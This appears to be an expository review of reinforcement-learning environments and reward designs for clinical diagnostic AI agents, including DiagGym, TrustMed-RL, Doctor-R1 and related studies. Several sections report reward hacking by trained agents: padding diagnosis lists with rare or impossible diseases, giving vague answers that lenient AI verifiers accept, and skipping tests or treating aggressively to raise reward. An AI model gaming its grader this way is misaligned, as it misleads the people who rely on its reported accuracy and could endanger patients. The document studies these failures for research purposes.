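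In the psychiatric study, automated checks screened for contradictions, hidden facts that slipped into the patient's opening statement, and too little variety. After these checks and the removal of near-duplicates, 96.5% of the 50,000 requested cases remained. Such a high rate could mean that the model writes coherent cases or that the checks are lenient. Schmidgall and colleagues describe the diagnoses in the training set as "a synthetic training signal rather than as validated clinical standards". Psychiatrists validated the 127 cases used for automated testing, but this does not provide an error rate for the 48,243 used in training.

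Qiu and colleagues had several language models generate sequences of test results for hospital patients, then asked GPT-4o and three experienced physicians whether the sequences made sense. GPT-4o approved 92.4% of the sequences from Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model, but a majority of the physicians approved only 44 of a random 100. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 88.8% and 54. They were close only for the team's own specially trained generator, at 96.9% and 95. GPT-4o is older than the models that check cases at Google, and the study covered sequences of test results rather than whole cases. Still, gaps of 48 and 35 points make one model's approval of another's case weak evidence that a doctor would approve it too.

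Wrong recorded diagnoses do more harm to training when the errors share a pattern. If a few errors are scattered at random, GRPO pushes the agent towards a wrong answer in those cases, but in a different direction each time, so the pushes partly cancel over thousands of cases. If the model that writes the cases always gives too much weight to a particular symptom, the pushes all go the same way and the agent learns the mistake. A checker from the same model family probably makes the same mistake. Imperfect cases can still be useful, since the agent trained on the unreviewed psychiatric cases improved on its starting model when psychiatrists played the patients. But premise 1 is only half true, because developers know which diagnosis is in the record, but whether it is correct depends on an earlier judgement by doctors or a language model.

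### Matching against a closed list

No judge is needed to compare the agent's diagnosis with the recorded one if the agent can choose only from a fixed list. In *Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained a system called LA-CDM on hospital cases of four abdominal diseases. The agent's instructions name the possible diagnoses, so the software only has to check whether the answer equals the recorded one.

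LA-CDM uses one language model in two roles. As the hypothesis agent, the model names the most likely disease and gives its confidence from 0 to 10. As the decision agent, it reads that hypothesis and either orders another test or commits to a diagnosis. Training alternates between three goals. The model learns to name the right disease from partial information by imitating correct answers. One reward trains it to state its confidence accurately. A second reward, based on whether the final diagnosis is correct and on the cost of the tests, trains it to choose tests and decide when to stop.

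The confidence reward shows what an exact check makes possible. If the agent states a confidence c, converted to a number between 0 and 1, it receives log(c) when the hypothesis is right and log(1 − c) when it is wrong, before rescaling. Suppose its real chance of being right is p. Its expected reward is then

p log(c) + (1 − p) log(1 − c)

which is highest when c equals p. An agent that is right 60% of the time can expect −0.67 if it states 60%, but −0.98 if it claims 90%, because the occasional confident mistake costs so much. Honesty about uncertainty is therefore the best policy, provided that the check is correct. If a lenient judge accepted some wrong answers, the same formula would teach the agent to state its chance of being accepted rather than its chance of being right.

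To get this exactness, the environment excludes patients with any disease outside its list of four, and the list itself is a large hint, as the answer options were in CRAFT-MD. LA-CDM also uses only test results that the hospital recorded. If the agent orders any other test, it receives a message that the test is unavailable and must choose again. This avoids invented results, but the message reveals that the original doctors did not order the test. Microsoft's team removed this clue from its benchmark by inventing results. The agent also cannot learn the value of a test that nobody performed.

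### DiagGym and DiagAgent

Qiu and colleagues allow any diagnosis and any common test, so they need a source of results that no hospital recorded. They built DiagGym by training a 7-billion-parameter language model on 114,239 hospital records. The model learned to predict each examination's result from the examination's name, the earlier results and the patient's profile, which includes the final diagnosis. DiagGym can generate a result for a test the patient never had in about half a second on a single processor.

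In this set-up, DiagAgent starts with a written summary of the symptoms and history rather than a conversation with a patient. It orders examinations one at a time and should reach a diagnosis within 12 turns. In one case, a patient has nausea and abdominal pain that has moved to the lower right. DiagAgent orders a blood count, which shows raised neutrophils, the white cells that increase in many infections. It then orders a CT scan, which shows a swollen appendix with inflamed fat around it, and diagnoses appendicitis.

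The reward has three parts:

- 1 point if the diagnosis matches the recorded one, and 0 if it does not.
- Up to 0.5 points for ordering the same examinations as a reference list taken from the hospital record. The score is half of F1, which is twice the number of shared examinations divided by the total length of the two lists.
- 0.1 points for finishing within the turn limit.

Suppose DiagAgent orders five tests, three of which are on the reference list of four. F1 is 6/9, or 0.67, so the reward for the tests is 0.33. If DiagAgent also finishes promptly, the total is 1.43 with the right diagnosis and 0.43 with the wrong one.

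A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, judges whether the two diagnoses mean the same thing and which tests on the two lists match, so 1.5 of the 1.6 available points depend on its judgments. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, filtered the reference list of tests, keeping those it judged most informative and leaving out routine ones.

Qiu and colleagues then trained agents with different parts of the reward. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter version, on 750 hospital cases that were not in its training data.

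| Training | Average turns | Share of reference tests ordered | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 worked examples | 8.4 | 47% | 36% |
| The same, then reward for the diagnosis | 4.5 | 34% | 60% |
| The same, then reward for diagnosis and tests | 5.5 | 47% | 61% |

Rewarding correct diagnoses accounts for nearly all of the gain in accuracy, but it also taught the agent to stop earlier and skip many tests that the hospital's doctors had ordered. Reaching the right diagnosis with fewer tests may be good medicine, or it may mean that the agent learned which of DiagGym's results reveal the diagnosis, since DiagGym generates every result with the diagnosis in its input. The reward is the same in both cases. Rewarding tests as well brings back the skipped ones, but it favours the original doctors' choices even where another route would have been as good.

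The larger, 14-billion-parameter DiagAgent diagnosed about 63% of these cases correctly, 11 points ahead of the best of the other systems, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. DiagGym supplied the examination results in that test, so an agent that had learned patterns specific to DiagGym would have had an advantage. A separate test avoided this problem by using real hospital results. The agents received the results up to the last step and only had to give the diagnosis. DiagAgent was right 88% of the time and led by about 9 points. At least part of what it learned therefore applies to real results, though in this test someone else had already chosen the examinations.

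An agent can diagnose a patient correctly and still miss important steps in their care, as one of the team's failure cases shows. The patient was unstable from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy. DiagAgent ordered a pregnancy test and then a pelvic ultrasound, and quickly reached the right diagnosis. But it never called for resuscitation or alerted the surgeons, the two steps that physicians had weighted most heavily in their marking scheme for the case. Qiu and colleagues point out that they trained it to diagnose, not to treat. Systems meant to handle the whole consultation also need rewards for management and communication, which a recorded diagnosis cannot provide. In ResidencyRL, the diagnosis counts for two-ninths of the main score.

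### Rare diseases and vague answers

DiagAgent commits to one diagnosis, whereas the agent built by Hua and colleagues first gives a list, which offers more ways to earn reward without knowing the answer. The agent reads a patient's history and a description of tissue under the microscope, then names up to ten possible diagnoses in order of likelihood and further tests to distinguish between them. In a second turn, it receives test results and gives a final diagnosis. The verifier, Qwen2.5-32B, finds where the recorded diagnosis ranks in the list.

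If the recorded diagnosis is in position i on a list of n, the reward is

e^(−i/τ) / (e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−n/τ))

where τ (tau) is a setting that the developers choose. A correct diagnosis earns more when it comes earlier and when the list is shorter. In the first turn, τ is 0.8. A correct diagnosis in first place then earns 0.73 on a list of three and 0.71 on a list of ten, so seven spare guesses cost less than 0.02. For cases that include test results, τ rises to 1.5 and the same two lists earn 0.56 and 0.49, which makes padding more expensive.

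Training exposed two weaknesses in the matching that let the agent raise its reward without diagnosing better. Some training cases had rare diseases as their answer, so the agent began to add rare diseases to every patient's list, including some that were impossible for the patient's sex. It also gave diagnoses so broad that they fitted many diseases, and the verifier tended to accept them.

GRPO makes even a badly placed lucky guess worthwhile. Hua and colleagues sample four attempts at each case. Suppose three miss and the fourth has the right rare disease in third place on a list of ten. Its reward is only 0.06, but its advantage in standard GRPO is +1.73, exactly what a correct first guess would have received in that group. (This leaves aside a bonus of 0.1 for tests that could separate the listed diagnoses.)

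The team added a penalty of 0.3 and gave the verifier stricter instructions. If any diagnosis on the list plainly contradicts the recorded one, such as testicular cancer when the patient has ovarian cancer, the whole list scores as a miss and incurs the penalty. The same happens if the agent names a disease that does not exist. To catch vague answers, the verifier also receives the diagnoses that the original pathologists considered and rejected. A diagnosis broad enough to cover most of those in addition to the correct one triggers the penalty.

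These rules are sensible, but they make the judge's task harder. The verifier, prompted to act as a professional pathologist, now has to recognize contradictions, invented diseases and overly broad answers as well as synonyms. When the team tried a smaller verifier, it made serious errors in counting and judgement. The test for vagueness also needs a list of rejected diagnoses, which only 384 of the 959 training cases have. Hua and colleagues compare several versions of the ranking reward but report no run without the penalty, so the size of its effect is unknown.

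The printed examples suggest that some vagueness remained. In one, a 96-year-old woman has a growth on her eyelid, and the recorded diagnosis is Kaposi sarcoma, a tumour linked to the virus HHV-8. The trained agent first listed ten possible diagnoses. None was Kaposi sarcoma, and eight began with "metastatic", including "metastatic tumor" and "metastatic epithelial tumor". The agent then requested "FISH, PCR, etc.", naming two laboratory methods without saying what to test for. The simulator that supplies test results has access to the diagnosis, and it replied that both tests were positive for HHV-8. The agent then diagnosed Kaposi sarcoma. The simulator's reply to a vague order had pointed the agent to a diagnosis it had not listed, whereas Microsoft's gatekeeper is instructed to refuse such orders.

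Across 386 test cases, the trained agent's first list contained the right diagnosis 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.6% for a model of the same size that had learned from worked examples. The trained agent's final diagnosis was right 38.2% of the time, and the other model's 30.1%. QwQ-32B, a larger general reasoning model, reached 48.2% on the final diagnosis without this training. The list score counts a hit anywhere on the list, so a higher score could reflect better judgement or just more guesses. With a simple reward of 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, the lists averaged 9.6 entries out of a possible ten. The ranking reward shortened them to 7.4 while slightly improving the hit rate, which is good evidence that it discouraged some padding.

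Hua and colleagues had three stronger models mark the test answers, to avoid relying on the verifier used in training. A human expert also marked 50 cases, and the expert's marks agreed with the models' at a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 for the lists and 0.65 for the final diagnoses. That is respectable agreement, but the three models' marks often differed from one another. This table gives the share of the 110 English cases in which each judge found the right diagnosis on the first list.

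| Agent | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-Max | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, without this training | 42.7% | 43.6% | 41.8% |
| Hua and colleagues' trained agent | 60.9% | 68.8% | 56.4% |
| DiagAgent (14 billion parameters) | 65.5% | 53.6% | 44.5% |

Within each row, only the judge changes, and the answers are the same. DiagAgent ranks first of nine models when DeepSeek-R1 is the judge and seventh when GPT-5 is. The judges' instructions probably contribute to this disagreement, since they allow "a close approximation" of the right diagnosis and omit the rule against vague answers. DiagAgent scored highest with Qwen2.5-Max, which is from the same model family as the verifier used to reward it in training. It may have learned to give answers that this family scores highly, but 110 cases are too few to be confident, and the judges agreed more closely on the Chinese cases.

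Premise 3 therefore holds when the agent chooses from a closed list of diagnoses, but weakens when it can answer in its own words. CRAFT-MD's grader agreed closely with dermatologists, but the answers it graded came from models that had not been trained on its grades. Training reinforces any answer the grader accepts, including wrong ones, so grading mistakes that are rare on ordinary answers can become common on a trained agent's answers.

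### Splitting the error in two

To test the rest of the argument, researchers need to find out how far a simulated score departs from the score people would give, and why. They can do this by replacing the simulated patients and examiners with humans, one role at a time. Suppose an agent receives these invented average scores out of 100 on the same set of cases.

| Patient | Examiner | Average score |
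|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Language model | 80 |
| Human | Language model | 70 |
| Human | Human | 62 |

The simulated score is 18 points too high, if the human examiners are the standard. On the same transcripts, with human patients, the language model gives 8 points more than the human examiners, which is examiner error. The other 10 points appear when a simulated patient replaces the human one and the examiner stays the same. In general:

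total error = examiner error on the same transcript + change caused by replacing the human patient

Examiner error bears on premise 3 and on every other mark a language model gives. The change caused by replacing the patient bears on premise 2. Measuring only the total can mislead, because the effects of a strict examiner and an easy patient may cancel out. The same subtraction works for the gain from training if each single score is replaced by the difference between the trained and untrained agents' scores.

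Schmidgall and colleagues made these comparisons in the psychiatric study, where the standardized gain from training was about three times as large in the fully simulated test as in the psychiatrists' assessment. The human patients typed through a different interface from the one in the simulation, so the part of the difference attributed to replacing the patient also includes any effect of the interface. The split also depends on which transcripts both examiners mark. A language model that overrates conversations with human patients may overrate simulated ones by more or less, so marking the simulated transcripts by hand could divide the total differently.

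Replacing the patient and the examiner leaves the case unchanged, so neither part of the split measures an error in the recorded diagnosis. If Wendi's record had blamed the wrong drug for her swollen lips, an actor playing her would have given the same misleading history, and a human examiner who trusted the record would have marked the wrong answer as correct.

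## Environments that compute the reward by fixed rules

With a closed list of diagnoses, software can mark the final answer exactly. To cover the rest of the encounter without an AI judge, a designer can also write rules for the findings, the replies and the value of each decision. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) does this for three simplified tasks: deciding whether to renew a prescription, assessing acute chest or abdominal pain, and choosing the dose of a drug that prevents blood clots. The only language model in the set-up is the agent, a small version of Google's MedGemma.

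### A patient made of yes-or-no findings

In the chest and abdominal pain task, the software first draws a hidden risk level for the patient (low, moderate or high). It then draws whether each of 18 findings, such as low blood pressure or raised troponin (a sign of heart damage), is present or absent, and these stay fixed for the whole encounter. The agent starts with a line such as "adult with acute chest pain". On each of up to 12 turns, it either asks about one finding or commits to one of five actions. The simulator looks up each finding and reports it, so facts can't be lost, as Wendi's weekend drinks were.

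The reward is a formula:

reward = U(state, action) − 0.03 × number of questions

U is a table in which the designers give each action a value for each hidden state. The paper does not include the table, but the rewards in its sample conversations imply two entries. In one emergency, asking four questions and then choosing emergency treatment earned 0.83, so emergency treatment has a value of 0.95. Admitting the same patient to hospital after one question earned 0.17, so admission has a value of 0.20.

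Because Murphy and Saenz chose every probability and utility, they can calculate the best possible policy, which they call the oracle. Before each question, the oracle calculates which action would be best after each possible answer. It asks the question only if the expected gain in utility is more than 0.03. On average, it asks 3.9 questions. A panel of doctors could not supply such an exact standard, but the oracle is exact only for these invented patients and utilities.

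Fixed rules also require the agent to state its actions in a form that software can read. Murphy and Saenz's agent writes each action in a set format. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) describes a looser format, in which the agent can reason freely as long as it puts its request for data or its treatment recommendation between special tags. A program extracts the tagged text by matching patterns, so no model has to interpret what the agent meant. But if the program finds no valid action, nothing happens and the agent loses the turn, which makes a formatting mistake as harmful as a wasted question.

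### How a utility table determines the best policy

An invented example with two diseases and one question shows how much depends on the utilities. Of the patients who come with a sore throat, 20% have strep throat, a bacterial infection, and 80% have a virus. The agent can prescribe an antibiotic or not. Before deciding, it can ask for the result of a throat swab, which costs 0.03 and, in this example, always identifies the disease. The designer chooses these utilities:

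| Disease | Antibiotic | No antibiotic |
|---|---|---|
| Strep throat | 1 | 0.5 |
| Virus | 0.7 | 1 |

If the agent treats nobody, its average reward is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.90. If it asks for the swab and treats only strep throat, it always chooses the best action and receives the penalty for one question, so its average reward is 0.97. The next table compares these results with those after the designer changes a single entry.

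| Policy | Original utilities | Untreated strep throat worth 0.9 | Antibiotic for a virus worth 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.76 | 0.76 | **0.98** |
| Treat nobody | 0.90 | **0.98** | 0.90 |
| Ask, then treat only strep throat | **0.97** | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A designer might make the first change because they believe most strep throats clear up without treatment, and the second because they have decided to ignore antibiotic resistance. Neither change alters the patients, the swab or the arithmetic, but the two resulting policies give opposite treatments. Under either change, asking for the swab lowers the reward by 0.03 and gains nothing, so an agent that learned to skip it would have learned what the designer rewarded.

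### Adding credit for informative questions

Murphy and Saenz wanted to know whether the final reward is enough to teach an agent to ask good questions. They trained agents with GRPO on two versions of the reward, three times each. The outcome-only version is the formula above. The other version adds credit for questions that reduce uncertainty about the hidden state. After each answer, the software recalculates the probability of each state and measures the remaining uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when one state is certain. The credits for individual questions add up to the total fall in entropy, so the training reward is

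outcome reward + 0.2 × (entropy at the start − entropy at the end)

This credit comes from individual steps, but GRPO still receives one number for the whole conversation. The credit is used only during training, and every test uses the outcome reward.

An informative question is not always useful. In the sore-throat example, the swab reduces entropy by 0.50 units and earns a credit of 0.10, more than three times its cost. If untreated strep throat has a utility of 0.9, the training reward is 1.07 for asking and 0.98 for treating nobody, so training favours asking even though the question is not worth its cost under the utility table. Murphy and Saenz acknowledge this weakness and suggest rewarding questions for their effect on the decision instead.

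They tested the agents on 60 new cases of chest or abdominal pain, with 12 attempts at each. The fourth column gives the share of the 35 moderate-risk cases in which at least one of the 12 attempts came within 0.03 of the oracle's reward.

| Training | Average reward, all cases | Average reward, high-risk cases | Moderate-risk cases with a near-oracle attempt | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
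| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 26% | 2.5 |
| Outcome only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 38% | 1.8 |
| Outcome plus information credit | 0.313 | 0.157 | 67% | 2.1 |

Outcome-only training raised the average reward, but the agent asked fewer questions and did worse on emergencies. In the emergency described above, its most common response was to ask one question and admit the patient. Admission is a tolerable choice for many of the more common cases, so an agent that consistently favours it loses little average reward.

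The information credit did better, most clearly on the moderate-risk cases, though the results of the separate training runs overlap on the overall average. The agent still asked about half as many questions as the oracle, and on high-risk cases it only matched the untrained model. Only two of the 60 cases were high-risk, so those figures illustrate a possible failure but do not measure how common it is. An average can easily hide such a failure, because a fall of 0.062 on two cases lowers the average over 60 by only 0.002.

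Performance on high-risk cases fell further in the prescription task, where seven of the 60 cases are high-risk. Murphy and Saenz first trained the agent on 800 worked examples, after which it averaged 0.318 overall and 0.195 on high-risk cases. Outcome-only reinforcement learning then raised the overall average to 0.431 but cut the high-risk average to 0.032, so the average on the other 53 cases must have risen from about 0.33 to 0.48. The average number of questions fell from 2.8 to 1.3. Information credit did not prevent the high-risk decline, as the agent trained with it ended at 0.415 overall and 0.043 on high-risk cases. Each result comes from a single training run, but the agent got worse at high-risk cases even though the reward in this task was free of judge error.

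Separating the two skills led the agent to ask too many questions. In this variant, the agent first gathers findings, with a reward for making the hidden state identifiable, and then chooses an action, with a reward for its utility. On the chest and abdominal pain task, it averaged 0.248 on the two high-risk cases at its best point in training, but Murphy and Saenz picked that point using the test cases themselves. By the end of training, the average was back to 0.158 and the agent was asking 5.0 questions per case, more than the oracle.

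Reinforcement learning also failed to make up for missing worked examples. Murphy and Saenz removed 70% of the high-risk examples before training a new agent on the chest and abdominal pain task, then tested it on 200 cases, 14 of them high-risk. It averaged 0.337 overall but −0.285 on the high-risk cases, even though at least one of the 12 attempts at each high-risk case was near-oracle. Further training with information credit raised the high-risk average to 0.092, but only two of the 14 cases still had a near-oracle attempt, so the agent had learned to avoid the worst outcomes but not to handle emergencies properly.

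### Rules around a language model in TrustMed-RL

Eighteen yes-or-no findings leave out most of what a doctor reads and sees. *TrustMed-RL* (Zhan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic environment, built from published reports of rare diseases, with more than 24,000 hand-annotated images. The environment uses rules for the procedure and language models for much of the content.

In TrustMed-RL, an encounter moves through fixed phases, each with its own permitted actions. While taking the history, the agent can ask a question, give a diagnosis, or begin the workup, which permanently ends the interview. During the workup, it can choose from 21 physical examinations and 42 tests, search the medical literature, or consult one of eight specialist departments. Software enforces limits of ten questions, 20 workup turns and three searches. It also refuses repeat orders and releases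 the written report on an image only when the agent consults the right department. If the agent orders a test the patient never had, TrustMed-RL reports the result as unavailable, whereas DiagGym generates one.

The rules can also check whether the agent notices a wrong image. In some cases, the software replaces a scan with one of a different type or body part. Before using any image, the agent must say whether it matches the order. The right answer is known because the software made the swap.

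Language models do the rest:

- OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra turned the published reports into case records.
- GPT-4.1-mini plays the patient and must list the numbered facts behind each answer, which makes its replies easier to audit.
- GPT-4.1-mini also compares the agent's diagnosis with the recorded one, with a correction based on databases of disease names.

The software checked the form of each new record, and 14,995 of 15,000 passed. Such a check can miss errors in content, as one printed encounter shows. A 27-year-old man with a lump in his testicle says he has not yet seen a doctor. The model that wrote the records was told to leave out all findings from after treatment, but the radiology report describes a scan taken four months into a course of steroids, which showed that his swollen lymph nodes had shrunk. The agent already favoured sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often responds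 to steroids, and then cited the shrinkage as further support. Every action was valid and the images passed the check, even though the agent had seen a scan result from after the encounter.

The databases make the judge more consistent, but not necessarily more likely to agree with doctors. If they list two names as the same disease, the judge cannot score the match as a failure. On 100 pairs of names drawn from one of these databases, this correction cut the judge's average error from 0.169 to 0.017. On 139 disputed pairs, where at least one physician and one other rater had agreed on a label, the share of labels the judge matched exactly stayed at 46%. Zhan and colleagues had selected the pairs on which AI judges disagreed most, so 46% is not the judge's usual accuracy. But the large improvement appeared only in the first test, where the database supplied both the questions and part of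 the answer.

### When the agent should defer to a doctor

TrustMed-RL's agent can end an encounter by deferring the case to a human clinician, either because an image looks wrong or because the agent doesn't know enough. A fixed table sets the reward for each ending, although the reward for a diagnosis also depends on the judge.

| How the encounter ends | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis, having obtained all the image reports | 1 |
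| Correct diagnosis, having obtained a quarter of them | 0.55 |
| Correct diagnosis, having obtained none | 0.10 |
| Wrong diagnosis after some workup | 0 |
| Wrong diagnosis with no workup | −0.05 |
| Deferring for lack of knowledge on a case with the "out of knowledge" label | 0.15, rising to 0.45 |
| Deferring for lack of knowledge on any other case | −0.05 |
| Reporting a swapped image, with the right reason | 0.90 |
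| Reporting a swapped image, with a wrong or missing reason | 0.65 |
| Reporting a swap that did not happen | −0.10 |
| Giving a diagnosis after accepting a swapped image | −0.10 |

The "out of knowledge" label comes from trials with other models. A case receives it if its evidence is complete but none of 20 attempts by two Qwen models reached the diagnosis. Three further models marked the attempts. The label therefore identifies cases that these models could not solve, which may differ from those in which a careful doctor would ask for help. The trained agent correctly diagnosed about 10% of the test cases that such trials had classed as unsolvable.

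On a case without the label, deferring costs 0.05 while a wrong diagnosis after some workup costs nothing. The agent therefore earns more by guessing, even when it has no idea what the disease is. Suppose it cannot name the disease and believes that the case has probability q of carrying the label. Late in training, its expected reward for deferring is

0.45q − 0.05(1 − q)

which is positive only when q is above 10%. At the start of training, when a correct deferral earns 0.15, q has to exceed 25%. Zhan and colleagues raised the reward over the first third of training, and in doing so they changed how uncertain an agent should be before it hands over a patient. A hospital that considered a wrong diagnosis worse than an unnecessary referral would want different numbers.

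TrustMed-RL's reward for a correct diagnosis encourages the agent to collect reports. After reinforcement learning, the agent obtained 73% of the available test findings, up from 57%, and its accuracy on 2,500 test cases rose from 24.7% to 37.1%. It also used 17.8 workup turns per case, up from 10.2. Murphy and Saenz penalize each question, but TrustMed-RL only limits the number of tests, so these longer investigations barely reduced the agent's reward.

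After training, the agent got worse at detecting swapped images, despite a reward of up to 0.90 that needed no judge. It caught 82% of scans of the wrong type, down from 92%, and 53% of scans of the wrong body part, down from 73%. Its false alarm rate also fell, from 3.9% to 2.2%, so it may have become less likely to flag any image. Zhan and colleagues suggest that training did not teach the agent to distinguish the two kinds of error well enough. They also caution that agents order different images, which complicates the comparison.

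### Blocking actions that are not possible

TrustMed-RL deducts 0.01 when the agent attempts an invalid action, but the share of invalid turns still rose from 0.6% to 4.0% during reinforcement learning. *Natural Language Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision-Making in Virtual Patient Simulations*, a 2025 workshop paper, describes an agent that cannot choose such actions, because a mask removes every action that is not clinically feasible at that moment. The agent reads a numerical representation of the clinical text along with the patient's physiological data, and is trained with PPO, the older method that GRPO simplifies.

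A feasible action can still harm the patient. The trained agent took 75% of the clinically indicated actions and avoided more than 96% of the harmful ones. Both figures matter, because an agent that did nothing would avoid every harmful action but take none of the indicated ones. They also require someone to have classified each action as indicated or harmful for each case. The agent followed a cautious checklist strategy, preferring completeness to efficiency, and was less safe with elderly patients. The mask cannot correct that because it controls only which actions are available, not which of them the agent chooses.

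### What the designer still has to judge

Fixed rules give the same sequence of actions the same reward every time, and anyone with the utility table can recalculate it. This makes it easier to notice when the table conflicts with what its designers want. In Murphy and Saenz's dosing task, the outcome-only agent asked 1.4 questions per case, while the oracle asked about 2.8. They called the agent's behaviour an exploit because it treated patients aggressively on little evidence. Another agent, trained with an information credit weighted at 0.1 instead of 0.2, asked 2.7 questions, which they considered better calibrated. But the outcome-only agent earned the higher reward, both overall (−0.012 against −0.036) and on patients at high risk of a clot (0.627 against 0.556).

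The differences are small and come from single training runs, so they do not establish that the aggressive policy is better. Murphy and Saenz judged the agents by whether they had enough evidence to justify their decisions, which the utility table left out. A doctor would probably want that evidence too. To include this criterion in the reward, someone would have to decide which findings justify each treatment and how much to deduct when one is missing.

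Murphy and Saenz say that their utilities have not been validated by clinical experts, and that their simulated patients never give vague, mistaken or conflicting answers. An agent could therefore master all three tasks without learning to handle a confused patient. They suggest using fixed rules to score work such as dose calculations and checks for dangerous drug combinations, and human preferences to score communication and how an agent expresses uncertainty.

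## Rewards from an examiner's marks on the whole consultation

A correct diagnosis does not guarantee good care, as DiagAgent's ectopic pregnancy case showed. To reward the rest of the consultation, a system has to score what the agent asked, how it spoke to the patient and what it recommended, and none of these has a single right answer.

Murphy and Saenz suggested using human preferences to score communication, but training produces more conversations than people could easily read. In Doctor-R1, Baichuan-M2 and ResidencyRL, language models mark the conversations instead.

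### Imitation before reward

AMIE, an earlier Google system for medical conversations, learned by imitation. Liévin and colleagues describe its training as a combination of self-play, in which the model took both the doctor's and the patient's part, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to reproduce simulated consultations. A later version, for patients who return for several visits, added reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward reflects people's preferences.

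*DOCTOR-R1* (Lai, Liu et al., 2025) compared imitation with reinforcement learning on the same 8-billion-parameter model. Imitation raised the model's score on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of test conversations about health, from 25.1 to 29.5. Reinforcement learning brought it to 31.7, or 36.3 when the agent could also look up its best earlier replies. The reward itself therefore gave an advantage of about two points over imitation, and the other 4.6 points came with the lookup.

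### A point for every answer

DoctorAgent-RL has no AI examiner during training. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DoctorAgent-RL*, built its 8,086 training cases from real Chinese consultations, so each case comes with a diagnosis and advice to compare with the agent's. The reward adds up three kinds of points:

- Up to 5 points for the diagnosis and up to 5 for the advice, depending on how many words they share with the recorded versions. The measure is F1, which DiagAgent's reward applied to lists of tests.
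- 1 point for each question that the simulated patient answers, and −2 for each one it refuses.
- −2 for each question in the wrong format, and −5 for reaching the turn limit without a diagnosis.

Feng and colleagues counted shared words because a fixed rule is harder to exploit than a score from a model. But word overlap is a poor measure of whether two answers mean the same thing, as two invented examples show. If the record contains "myocardial infarction", an agent that answers "heart attack" earns nothing for a correct diagnosis. If the recorded advice is "do not take antibiotics", the reply "take antibiotics" has an F1 of 0.67 and earns 3.3 of the 5 points. The team used a language model to compare meanings when they tested the finished agent.

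The simulated patient acts as a kind of examiner, because its decision to answer or refuse a question determines the mark for that question. An answer earns a point whether or not the question was useful. Encounters last at most ten turns, so nine answered questions earn 9 points, almost as much as a perfect diagnosis with perfect advice. The penalty for refusals is meant to discourage repetitive or unhelpful questions, but the agent also loses points when the patient refuses a sensible question because the record doesn't cover it.

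### Eight marks for every turn

In Doctor-R1, from Tsinghua University, an examiner marks each turn of the conversation from −5 to +5 on each of eight dimensions. The examiner reads the conversation so far, the agent's new reply, the private reasoning behind that reply, and a real doctor's reply for reference.

| Dimension | Weight |
|---|---|
| Safety | 1.0 |
| Reasoning | 1.0 |
| Medical accuracy | 1.0 |
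| Information gathering | 0.8 |
| Faithfulness to the real doctor's reply | 0.7 |
| Completeness | 0.7 |
| Empathy and clarity | 0.5 |
| Humility about uncertainty | 0.5 |

The software multiplies each mark by its weight, adds the results and divides by 31, the highest possible total. The reward for a turn therefore lies between −1 and 1. A veto can override this calculation. A negative mark for safety makes the reward −1 whatever the other marks are, and a negative mark for reasoning or accuracy makes it −0.75.

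Lai and colleagues report a failure that shows why they added the veto. A patient had had bronchitis for a month and mentioned taking over-the-counter medicines without naming them. The agent asked whether steam had helped and whether coughing brought on wheezing or a tight chest. The examiner gave the reply 4 for accuracy and 3 for reasoning, but −2 for safety, because the agent had not asked which medicines these were. The weighted marks come to +0.33, which would have rewarded the agent for a reply marked as unsafe, but the veto set the reward to −1.

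Unlike a single final score, marks for each turn can separate good questions from bad ones within an encounter. But the examiner has to judge each turn before seeing the rest of the consultation. The agent in the bronchitis case had not yet recommended any treatment and could have asked about medicines in its next message. A doctor who read the finished conversation might have found nothing wrong.

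The wording of the marking scheme can also discourage ordinary care. It reserves the lowest safety mark for wrong diagnoses, harmful treatments and recommendations of specific medicines. An examiner that applied this literally would veto a correct prescription, even though the agent is instructed to give a treatment plan.

When the encounter ends, the same examiner compares the diagnosis with the recorded one and awards 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for a wrong one. High-scoring turns also go into the memory, which later supplies the agent with two relevant examples at a time. An overgenerous mark can affect the agent twice, because it reinforces the reply and may also lead to the reply being used as an example. Two physicians who reviewed retrieved examples from about 30 cases rated 84% of the examples helpful and none harmful, which suggests that the worst replies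 are rarely retrieved.

The evidence for the examiner's individual marks is weaker. On 40 cases, its rankings correlated with the physicians' at just over 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. The examiner's correlation with another model, GPT-4.1, was higher, at 0.52. Lai and colleagues call the agreement moderately high, which is too generous for the physician figure.

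On 500 test cases, 1.8% of replies from a version trained without the veto received a negative safety mark, compared with 0.8% from the version trained with it. The paper's own examiner also gave these marks, so the comparison shows that the veto taught the agent to avoid negative marks. Whether the veto also made the agent safer depends on how often the examiner is right about safety.

### Marking schemes that a model writes

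Doctor-R1 applies the same eight dimensions to every patient. Baichuan-M2, a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan, instead trains on fragments of conversations, and a language model writes separate marking criteria for each fragment. Liévin and colleagues describe a simulated patient that answers from a case record and a second component that generates the criteria.

For example, if a fragment ended with Wendi mentioning "a blood pressure pill", the generated scheme could include a criterion for asking the pill's name. Doctor-R1's examiner could reward that question only under a general heading such as information gathering. A specific criterion is easier to mark because the agent either asked for the name or did not.

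Baichuan-M3 divides the consultation into four stages: taking the history, listing possible diagnoses, ordering tests and making the final diagnosis. Each stage has its own reward, and the agent moves on only when its work is good enough. The system also checks facts separately from the marking schemes.

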